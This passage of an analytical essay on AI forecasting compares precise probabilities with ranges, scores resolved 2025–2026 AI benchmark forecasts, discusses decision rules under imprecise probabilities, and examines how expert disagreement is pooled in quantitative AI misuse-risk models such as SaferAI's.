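Rounding sometimes helped most forecasters. Rounding their most extreme forecasts to seven equal bands slightly improved scores at the median, and clearly improved them under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. These forecasters had been overconfident, and the wider bands made their forecasts less extreme.

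### Whether this applies to AI in 2035

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show how valuable precision is on questions that take several years to resolve, and many AI timelines extend decades ahead.

It would also take a great many AI questions to find out. Suppose a forecaster's 37% is exactly right, and somebody rounds it to 40%. The expected loss is 0.03² = 0.0009 per question, while luck gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 0.029. Distinguishing that loss from luck at the usual level of confidence would take more than 4,000 independent questions. A larger error takes fewer questions to detect, about 43 if 40% is right and somebody says 10%. But the arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and the milestones along the way aren't independent of one another.

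So the study is good evidence for using exact probabilities to forecast next quarter's AI news, where forecasters get regular feedback. It gives no direct evidence about forecasts for 2035. Its result about extreme forecasts may apply best to those longer-range forecasts, because so many respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey answered 0% or 100%. Rounding those answers to less extreme probabilities might well improve them.

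The study also compared precise numbers with coarse ones, not numbers with ranges. Friedman and colleagues scored "45% to 55%" as 50%. That is reasonable when the range stands for a number the forecaster has in mind, and in that case the study supports Lewis's advice to say 37% instead of "roughly 0.4". But someone with an imprecise probability of 45% to 55% has no single number in mind.

### AI forecasts that have come due

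Some short-term AI forecasts have already resolved. Around the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked 421 people where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to assess the answers. AI Digest recruited most of the participants through its newsletter and social media. They were mostly junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

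Participants could add an 80% interval to their central forecast. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the intervals should contain the outcome:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
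| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(The OSWorld share may be slightly off, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% after publishing.)

On every question, most of the individual intervals contained the outcome, and the share that did averaged about 77%, close to the target. That is a good record, but only 111 to 149 people gave usable intervals for each question, and they may be better forecasters than those who didn't. The shares also don't show where the outcomes fell among the central forecasts, which a reader would need to know to judge the panel's disagreement.

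The median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the actual result, though partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median of the answers given before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median of those given after it was about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other when all the answers were combined.

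The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The survey gave people a starting figure that was several months old, but this explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, and all three ratings went up. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, which average about 0.26. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. A range of probabilities can't be scored by checking whether the outcome fell inside it, because the outcome is a yes or a no.

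The forecasters' results did not help settle who is right about the long run. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well, and the small difference could easily be chance. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, AI is "naively" on course for their median date of 2030. But those who expected a later date were about right too. Some people have long timelines because they think AI will improve slowly, and others because they think high benchmark scores won't mean much outside the test. A year of benchmark results can count against the first belief but is little evidence against the second. This makes it hard to weight experts on AI timelines by their performance on short-term questions.

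Most of the misses since then have been underestimates. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored his own forecasts and those of several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). As a LEAP panelist in August 2025, he had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

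Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment.

Todd counts three of his formal forecasts as inside his intervals and two as far too slow. At least one of the three is provisional, because it concerns revenue at the end of 2026. He also chose which forecasts to review, and several of them depend on whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many other panelists did the same, their misses are more like one shared mistake than several separate ones. He compares outcomes mainly with each group's central forecast, so we can't tell from his review whether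 the outcomes also exceeded the panel's highest forecasts.

Forecasters' largest error may be in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. He had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, so his Brier score will be 0.86 if the proof holds. A valid proof would also resolve the broader question about 2040 that LEAP panelists answered. The quarter who said more than 81% would score below 0.04, and the quarter who said less than 30% would score above 0.49.

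LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026 is still open. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

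Todd gives no newer measurement, but in late October he thought his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. Six hours would be far above all three medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's post gives no quartiles for this question, so we can't tell from the medians whether a quarter of the panel forecast 6 hours or more, or almost no one did.

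## Making decisions from a number or a range

Nobody can score Panel A's forecasts until the event happens or 2035 ends, but a government may have to act on them long before then. Suppose it can buy a safeguard for $25 million that would prevent a loss of $100 million if the event happens by 2035. If the probability of the event is p, going without the safeguard has an expected cost of $100p million, so buying it is cheaper on average whenever p is above 25%.

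The linear pool of 40% gives an expected loss of $40 million, so the government should buy. If the probability is reported as a range of 10% to 80%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $10 million to $80 million, which doesn't settle whether to buy. Someone who reports a range also needs a rule for choosing between options when the probabilities inside it favour different ones.

### Three rules for choosing with a range

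E-admissibility, the core of Isaac Levi's approach, permits any option that has the lowest expected cost under at least one distribution in the credal set. Waiting is cheapest at 10%, and buying is cheapest at 30% and 80%, so the government may do either.

The worst-case rule, which decision theorists call Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), selects the option whose highest possible expected cost is lowest. Buying costs $25 million whatever the probability, while waiting has an expected cost of up to $80 million, so the rule selects buying.

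Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best alternative. On average, buying costs $15 million more than waiting if 10% is right, and waiting costs $55 million more than buying if 80% is right. These are the maximum regrets for the two options, so this rule also favours buying.

The agreement ends if the safeguard costs $60 million:

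| Rule | Price of 25 | Price of 60 | Highest price at which the rule favours buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Buy (25 against 40) | Wait (60 against 40) | 40 |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either | Requires buying below 10, permits it up to 80 |
| Worst-case expected cost | Buy (25 against 80) | Buy (60 against 80) | 80 |
| Greatest regret | Buy (15 against 55) | Wait (50 against 20) | 45 |

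In this decision, the worst-case rule gives the same answers as trusting only the forecaster who says 80%. Minimax regret gives the same answers as using the midpoint of the range, 45%. Both rules, like the envelope, are therefore sensitive to a single extreme forecast.

The decision also depends on the width of the range. Limiting each forecaster's weight narrows the range to 28% to 52%, and the worst-case rule would then reject the $60 million safeguard. A government that uses this rule therefore has to defend its choice of range as carefully as other governments have to defend a single number.

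With more than two options, it can also matter whether the credal set includes averages of the forecasts. Suppose the government could also pay $11 million for a partial safeguard that halves the loss, while the full one still costs $25 million. The partial safeguard has the lowest expected cost only if the probability is between 22% and 28%. None of the three forecasters gives a probability in that range, so E-admissibility rules it out if the set contains only their forecasts, but permits it if the set includes their averages. A looser rule called maximality rejects an option only when a single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. It permits the partial safeguard with or without the averages, because the partial safeguard has a lower expected cost than the full one at 10% and a lower expected cost than waiting at 30%.

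### Refusing a certain gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for choosing with a range is acceptable, and concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. His argument uses two bets on the same event:

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against the event | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet on the event | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
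| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone offers a person the bet against the event and, immediately afterwards, the bet on it. The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money and doesn't change their mind about the event in between. Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both, because accepting both guarantees $5.

Elga describes two bets. The bet against an event wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the bet on the event has the reverse payoffs. The first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%, so anyone with an exact probability will accept at least one. Elga's example of an imprecise belief is a range of 10% to 80%, the same as Panel A's. The bet against the event has an expected loss of $5 at 80%, and the bet on it has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%. If someone with this range considers each bet separately,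 E-admissibility lets them refuse both and end up with nothing.

Elga considers three ways to forbid this while keeping the range. One is to narrow the range after each choice. A person who refuses the bet against the event would then remove every probability below 60% from the range and accept the bet on the event. Elga objects that a choice isn't evidence about the event. If it were, someone who puts on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain.

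Another proposal is that a person who refuses the bet against the event should plan to accept the bet on it, and keep to that plan. The last proposal is to judge the sequence as a whole, so that each refusal is acceptable but refusing both is not. Elga objects to both proposals by comparing someone who has refused the bet against the event with someone who was never offered it. When the bet on the event arrives, the two people stand to win or lose the same amounts, and they care only about money. Elga thinks it can't be irrational for only one of them to refuse.

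This objection is strong at the later choice, because by then the certain $5 is gone and the remaining bet is just a gamble. It is weaker before the betting starts, when someone comparing complete plans can see that accepting both bets beats refusing both under every probability. Even E-admissibility then rules out refusing both, provided the person will stick to the plan. Some philosophers think rational people do stick to such plans, while Elga sees no reason for them to stick to a plan that no longer serves what they want.

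The worst-case rule can avoid the problem without a binding plan. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a person who follows this rule and correctly predicts their own later choice will never refuse both bets. With a range of 10% to 80%, they can see that if they refuse the bet against the event, they will also refuse the bet on it and gain nothing. If they accept the bet against the event, they will also accept the bet on it, because the two together guarantee $5, so they accept both.

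Elga conceded this point in a correction, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but added that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Chandler also shows that E-admissibility can still permit someone who looks ahead to refuse both bets if they are unsure what they will do about the later one. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) rejects Elga's conclusion more broadly. It argues that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

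A government could make the same mistake if two departments decided separately. One might reject an investment that pays off only if the AI capability arrives by 2035, while the other rejects an investment that pays off only if it doesn't. If they considered the two together, they would see that making both investments guarantees a gain. Departments often don't know what others are considering, but if they shared one exact probability, they still wouldn't refuse both. This is a practical advantage of a single number, whether or not Elga is right about perfect rationality.

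### Prices that no member regrets

Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, uses bets to argue for ranges instead. He proposes that a group should never trade at a price that any member regrets. By regret he means the loss a member expects from the trade at the time the group makes it, before anyone knows the outcome:

regret from buying = price − member's probability, or zero if that is negative

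regret from selling = member's probability − price, or zero if that is negative

Suppose Panel A uses its linear pool to price a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If it buys at 40 cents, the forecaster who says 10% expects a loss of 30 cents and the one who says 30% expects a loss of 10 cents. If it sells at 40 cents, the forecaster who says 80% expects a loss of 40 cents. A linear pool gives a price at which no forecaster expects a loss from buying only if all the weight goes to the forecaster with the lowest probability. The price is then 10 cents, and the forecaster who says 80% expects a loss of 70 cents if the panel sells.

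A panel that uses the envelope buys only at 10 cents or less and sells only at 80 cents or more, so no member expects a loss from any trade. Elkin illustrates the appeal of this with a couple buying a used car. One thinks it is worth $10,000 and the other no more than $6,000. They compromise by paying $8,000, which the more sceptical partner regrets from the start. A neighbour who appraises cars then tells them it is worth at most $6,000.

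If the appraiser had instead valued the car at $10,000, a couple who refused to pay more than $6,000 would have missed a bargain. Elkin replies that people regret not betting only after they learn the outcome, so his rule doesn't need to count this regret. That reply seems mistaken, because members can also calculate in advance what they expect to lose by refusing. If someone offers Panel A the ticket for 20 cents, the forecaster who says 10% expects to lose 10 cents by buying it. By refusing, the one who says 30% gives up an expected gain of 10 cents, and the one who says 80% gives up 60 cents. The envelope still requires the panel to refuse. In a large survey with answers of both 0% and 100%, the group would have to refuse the ticket at every price between nothing and $1.

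Elkin's rule also assumes that refusing a trade leaves the group with nothing at stake. That is true of the ticket, but a government that doesn't buy the safeguard remains exposed to the $100 million loss. For the forecaster who says 10%, buying the safeguard for $25 million is $15 million worse in expectation than going without it, while for the other two, going without it is $5 million and $55 million worse than buying it, so neither choice avoids regret. The same exposure is why a cautious group might pay only $10 million for a ticket worth $100 million if the event happens, but up to $80 million for a safeguard against a loss of the same size.

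Linear pooling has an advantage when a group has to act. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem by Philippe Mongin about groups whose members value the outcomes in the same way. If such a group uses linear pooling, it will never favour an option that every member expects to be worse, and no other rule that produces a single distribution can guarantee this. In their rain example, a group using geometric pooling would pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain, although both members put the chance of no rain at 50% and would expect to lose a cent.

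This guarantee does not hold when members want different things. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two friends who don't know whether a film is a nature documentary or a heist story. One likes documentaries and thinks there is a 75% chance that it is a documentary. The other likes heist stories and thinks there is a 75% chance that it is a heist story, so both want to go. Pooling their beliefs gives each kind a 50% chance, which is too low for either friend to want to see the film. A panel of AI experts could have the same problem if its members disagree about which outcomes are good as well as how likely they are.

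### Deciding whether to pay for research

A government that is unsure about the safeguard could pay for research before deciding. The expected value of perfect information is how much it would save, on average, by learning for certain whether the event will happen. It is also the most that any research into that question could be worth.

With perfect information, the government would buy the $25 million safeguard only if the event were coming, at an expected cost of 25p. Without it, the government chooses the cheaper of 25 and 100p. The value of perfect information is therefore

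min(25, 100p) − 25p

| Probability | Expected cost without research | Expected cost with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 25 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Linear pool, 40% | 25 | 10 | 15 |

At 40%, a $10 million study that settled the question would be worth buying, but only the forecaster who says 30% would agree. The other two would reject it. One thinks the government probably doesn't need the safeguard and the other is fairly sure it does, so neither thinks the study is likely enough to change the decision to justify its price.

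In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) recommends reporting the lowest and highest values of perfect information across the whole credal set. He proves that the lowest always comes from one of the original distributions, while the highest may come from a mixture of them. For the safeguard, the highest value is $18.75 million, at a probability of 25%, where buying and waiting have the same expected cost. None of the three forecasters gives 25%, but a weighted average of their forecasts can equal it. The full range is therefore $5 million to $18.75 million.

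If research costs more than $18.75 million, no distribution in the set justifies it. Between $5 million and $18.75 million, whether it is justified depends on the distribution. Below $5 million, every distribution would justify research that gave a conclusive answer, but research on AI will rarely do that, so even a study this cheap might not be worth its price.

Iskandar applies the method to a model of treatments for the side effects of chemotherapy. A standard calculation with one distribution valued perfect information at about £329 per patient, but the value ranged from £84 to £514 across the credal set. If research had to be worth at least £250 per patient, the single figure would meet that threshold, but the range extends below it, so the conclusion depends on disputed assumptions. Which treatment was better also varied across the set.

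The range of values doesn't show how much information is worth to someone who follows a particular decision rule. For a government that uses the worst-case rule, information lowers the highest expected cost from $25 million to $20 million, a saving of $5 million. That saving equals the bottom of the range, but Iskandar shows that the value of information under the worst-case rule can also lie above the top. Suppose one option gains 1 if an event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, another does the reverse, and the event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Each option has a worst case of −1, while perfect information guarantees 1, an improvement of 2. Under any single probability, perfect information improves the expected result by at most 1.

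Information can even do harm under the worst-case rule. In the earlier dilation example, a fair coin had a 50% chance of heads until a witness compared it with a mystery coin, which widened the range to 0% to 100%. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Someone who hasn't heard the witness expects to gain 10 cents, so they will buy it. After hearing the witness, whatever the witness says, their worst case is losing all 40 cents, so they will refuse. Someone who foresees this would pay almost 10 cents to avoid hearing the witness.

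Iskandar proves that under the worst-case rule, information never has negative value if the decision-maker can commit in advance to a plan that ignores it. In the coin example, the person could decide beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the witness says. A government that funds AI research can usually make such a plan too, although officials may find it hard to stick to after a report has made them less sure.

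### Reporting a range and acting on a number

One compromise is to report the panel's range and adopt a single probability for decisions. The range shows when the choice of probability matters. If the safeguard costs $5 million, every member of Panel A favours buying it, so the government doesn't need to settle whether the probability is 30% or 40%. If it costs $35 million, the decision depends on the pooling rule, so someone has to justify the probability used.

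Elga objects to a similar compromise, in which people keep a range but bet according to its midpoint. With a range of 10% to 80%, they would value a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at exactly $45. He asks why evidence that can't justify a belief of exactly 45% should justify a price of exactly $45. A government can answer that the evidence doesn't determine its number, and that another government could reasonably choose a different one. Elga allows that different exact probabilities may be reasonable on the same evidence. When the range reports a panel's views, the compromise also doesn't require any member to hold an imprecise belief, because the range describes disagreement among the experts and the single number is the government's.

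The justification the number needs depends on what it represents. If it is the government's estimate of the probability, the government must defend the weights it gives the experts, whether it bases them on track records or assumes that each expert is equally likely to be right. Iskandar accepts a weighted average when people can defend the weights, but argues that adding weights they cannot defend hides the imprecision.

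The number might instead reflect caution. A government that believes the probability is 40% but acts as if it were 80% should say so, or readers will mistake the 80% for its forecast. It would be clearer to include the caution in the value the government assigns to the loss. If it considers the harm as bad as losing $200 million, a probability of 40% gives an expected loss of $80 million, which already justifies paying $60 million for the safeguard.

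The government also needs to use its number consistently. If one department used 80% because it feared the event and another used 10% because it feared wasting money, they could refuse both of Elga's bets and miss the guaranteed $5. Using the midpoint of every range doesn't make the numbers consistent. In the earlier example of three forecasters who are each certain of a different decade, every decade has a midpoint of 50%. Someone who relied on these midpoints would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens in a given decade. Tickets for all three decades could then cost $1.50, although only one can pay. The government should therefore take its numbers from one probability distribution, and choose the weights behind that distribution before it knows which decision they will favour.

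## Expert disagreement in estimates of AI capability thresholds

Many AI companies have tied their safety measures to capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a company or regulator thinks the risk changes or wants extra safeguards. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that could help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack. Setting such a threshold involves three forecasts that people often confuse:

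- when AI will pass some test of the ability
- whether a system that passes could do the same thing in the real world
- how much that ability would raise the probability of harm

Experts can agree on a forecast while disagreeing about the estimates behind it. Suppose two experts both put an 18% chance on AI having some dangerous ability by 2030, and both think no system could have it without passing a certain test. The first puts a 90% chance on AI passing by then, and a 20% chance on it having the ability if it passes. The second's estimates are 20% and 90%. Whether their forecasts are combined into a single probability or a range, the result is 18%, with no sign of disagreement. If AI passes the test next month, the first expert's forecast will rise to 20% and the second's to 90%.

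### When AI will pass the test

In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The question covered only performance on the test. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

The experts' median forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. Task length would more than double in eight months, from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and then take three or four years to more than double again. The two medians may come from different experts, so perhaps no individual expert expects this slowdown.

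Knowing exactly when AI will reach the eight-hour threshold would not tell us how dangerous it will be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who uses the system, whom they attack and how well the victims can defend themselves. The paper adds that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are more useful for showing that a capability exists than how likely or harmful its use would be. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper broadly agreed that benchmarks should be tailored to specific risk scenarios.

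### A biology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts thought AI would not do that until after 2030, but testing in spring 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it.

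The median estimate can rise fivefold even if most experts don't change their estimates. Suppose three experts put the present risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.5%. If AI passes the test, the first would raise their estimate to 1.5% and the other two would keep theirs, so the median would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. The real panel may have looked nothing like this, but only the individual changes can show whether it did.

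It's also unclear what the experts should believe now. When AI passes a test five years early, that is some reason to think the test was easier than it looked, or less like real laboratory work. An expert who had said "1.5% if AI passes" and drew that conclusion could reasonably settle on a lower figure.

Later evidence supports both reactions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models now score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for human experts. The evidence of practical help is much weaker. A 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with AI and plans they made without it. In trials at Anthropic, participants' scores for written protocols were 1.82 times as high with help from its Opus 4 model and 1.97 times as high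 with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Those trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be chance. Experts can still disagree as much as before about what the virology result means, even though the question of when AI would pass the test is settled.

### How SaferAI gets from a test score to a risk

The research group SaferAI has developed a method that tries to cover the whole path from test to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

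1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors, which are quantities that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose a benchmark that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if AI could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
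6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the total harm.

For an attack by people using AI, the basic formula is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For instance, if 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm would be $40 million. The chance of success is usually also a product, of the chances of completing each essential step, because an attack fails if any of those steps fails.

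SaferAI collects the estimates using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and reasons as a group, and then each give a final answer. For every factor at every level of AI ability, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might give a step a 30% chance of success, with a plausible range of 15% to 50%, and be 80% sure of that range.

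The analyst turns each answer into a distribution. For probabilities, this is a beta distribution with its peak at the expert's best guess. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the analyst uses a PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum a to a maximum b with a peak at m. Its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

With a minimum of 10, a best guess of 20 and a maximum of 90, the mean is 30, well above the best guess because of the long upper tail.

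The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the expert's distributions, multiplies the values to get the total harm, and repeats this many times. The results show how unsure the expert is about the average yearly harm, but not how much harm would vary from year to year by chance. Murray and colleagues warn that the method therefore probably underestimates risks that come mainly from rare, enormous losses.

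### What the cyber experts disagreed about

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The workload was heavy because the scenario's ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability required 50 sets of estimates per person per round.

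The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, AI can make it at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed, but the number of attackers has no such limit.

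Some experts tended to give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, and others didn't. If panel members are equally well informed, an expert whose best guess is far from the others' has a reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance from the group average and range width for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert is overconfident, because the expert could be right when the group is wrong.

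For all nine scenarios, the team also simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles, such as an experienced tester of company defences. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI would raise the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

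The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all five answers came from the same model and probably share its mistakes. A reader who saw only the simulated panel would think the question much more settled than it is. The results for the other eight scenarios rest on these simulated answers, which a single human expert checked for implausible values. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet.

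### Where nine models become one distribution

The nine experts' answers form nine separate models of the same attack until the final simulation. Each run of that simulation picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and records the total harm. The results of many runs are then combined into a single distribution that includes the experts' disagreement. This distribution is a linear pool in which each expert has a weight of one ninth.

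Some disagreement may disappear earlier, because the experts revise their answers after the discussion and the analyst uses only the second round. This loses nothing if they changed their minds for good reasons, but if some of them just deferred to a confident colleague, the simulation can't recover their original answers.

When a quantity has no upper limit, one expert can largely determine the pool's average. Suppose eight experts think AI would double the harm and one thinks it would multiply it by 100. The average is a 13-fold increase, although the middle half of the answers are all 2. The human panel's average was also above the range containing the middle half of the simulated values. This alone doesn't show whether one or two experts were very worried or all nine saw a small chance of disaster.

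The analyst could easily preserve that information by labelling each simulated result with the expert who produced it. Sorting the results by label would give nine curves, and the analyst could use the law of total variance to calculate how much of the total spread comes from disagreement. Murray and colleagues considered imprecise probabilities but preferred ordinary ones, partly because calculating with sets of probabilities can take a lot of computing. That objection is fair when every factor has its own set of probabilities, but it doesn't apply to reporting the lowest and highest of the nine totals, which the computer has already calculated.

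### Pooling before or after the steps

SaferAI runs each expert's whole model separately because an expert who gives a high estimate for one factor will often give high estimates for others. An analyst could instead pool the experts' answers for each factor and run a single model, but the result can be very different. Suppose an attack needs three independent steps, and one expert gives each step a 20% chance of success while the other gives each step 60%. Running their models separately gives overall chances of 0.8% and 21.6%, which average 11.2%. Averaging their answers first gives each step a 40% chance and the attack a 6.4% chance.

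| Method | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| First expert alone | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Second expert alone | 0.6³ = 21.6% |
| Pool each step, then multiply | 0.4³ = 6.4% |
| Multiply for each expert, then pool | (0.8% + 21.6%) / 2 = 11.2% |

Both pooled answers use the same six numbers and equal weights, but one is almost twice the other. This ratio grows with the number of steps. With ten steps, pooling first gives about 0.01% and pooling last gives about 0.3%, nearly 29 times as much.

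An analyst can pool the experts' estimates for each step and then combine the steps, or combine each expert's own estimates across the steps and pool the results last. Pooling first is correct if being right about one step has nothing to do with being right about the next, as might be true of an expert in breaking into networks and an expert in ransom negotiations. But disagreements about AI often come from a general view of how useful it is. In that case, an expert with a better overall picture of what AI can do is probably closer to the truth on every step, so the analyst should pool last, because pooling first understates the risk.

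Pooling the experts' estimates for each step before multiplying them can also overstate the risk of the whole attack, when the expert who gives the higher figure for one step gives the lower figure for another. If one expert gives two steps 20% and 60% and the other gives them 60% and 20%, each puts the whole attack at 12%, but averaging first gives 40% for each step and 16% for the attack.

It is not entirely clear from SaferAI's two papers whether the team averaged its simulated experts' estimates first or ran each expert separately. The method paper describes taking a simple average of their estimates for each factor, while the cyber study describes only running one expert at a time. If the team averaged the simulated answers first, the order of pooling could explain a small part of the gap between the human and simulated totals. The lower estimates for quantities would still explain most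 of the gap.

The same problem arises within one expert's estimates. Suppose an expert can't decide whether AI helps attackers a lot, giving each step of a three-step attack a 60% chance of success, or only slightly, giving each step a 20% chance. If both views seem equally likely, the expert's probability for the whole attack should be 11.2%. SaferAI's simulation would give 6.4% because it draws the value for each step separately, ignoring that an expert who is wrong about one step is likely to be wrong about the others. The method therefore preserves the correlation between steps that comes from disagreement between experts, but not the correlation that comes from this kind of uncertainty within each expert.

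### When nobody knows how the steps are linked

The 0.8% and 21.6% depend on the steps being independent. If an expert gives each step's overall chance of success and knows nothing about how the steps are linked, that expert's answers put only these limits on the chance that all three succeed:

lowest possible chance = max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2)

highest possible chance = min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

For the expert who gives each step a 60% chance, the chance that all three steps succeed can be anywhere from 0% to 60%. It is 60% if the steps always succeed or fail together, perhaps because a badly run company is weak everywhere. It is 0% if every attack fails at some step, which is possible because each step fails 40% of the time and three sets of failures that hardly overlap can cover every case. For the expert who says 20%, the limits are 0% and 20%, so the panel's range widens from 0.8–21.6% to 0–60%.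 A p-box could carry these limits through a longer calculation, but the result would usually be too wide to be useful.

SaferAI avoids most of this by asking its experts to estimate the chance that each step succeeds if the attacker has already succeeded at the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the right overall chance however the steps are linked. If the same figures are treated as conditional chances, the range goes back to 0.8–21.6%. This works only if the experts remember the condition. An expert who estimates 60% for the average company at the third step, forgetting that the attacker has already beaten two of the company's defences, has not estimated the conditional chance.

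Murray and colleagues also don't model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, though more people will probably attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat their factors as independent and that this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. They explain that modellers do it anyway because five factors have 10 pairs that might be linked and ten factors have 45, and asking experts to estimate every link could add more uncertainty than it removes.

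### Thresholds that depend only on a test

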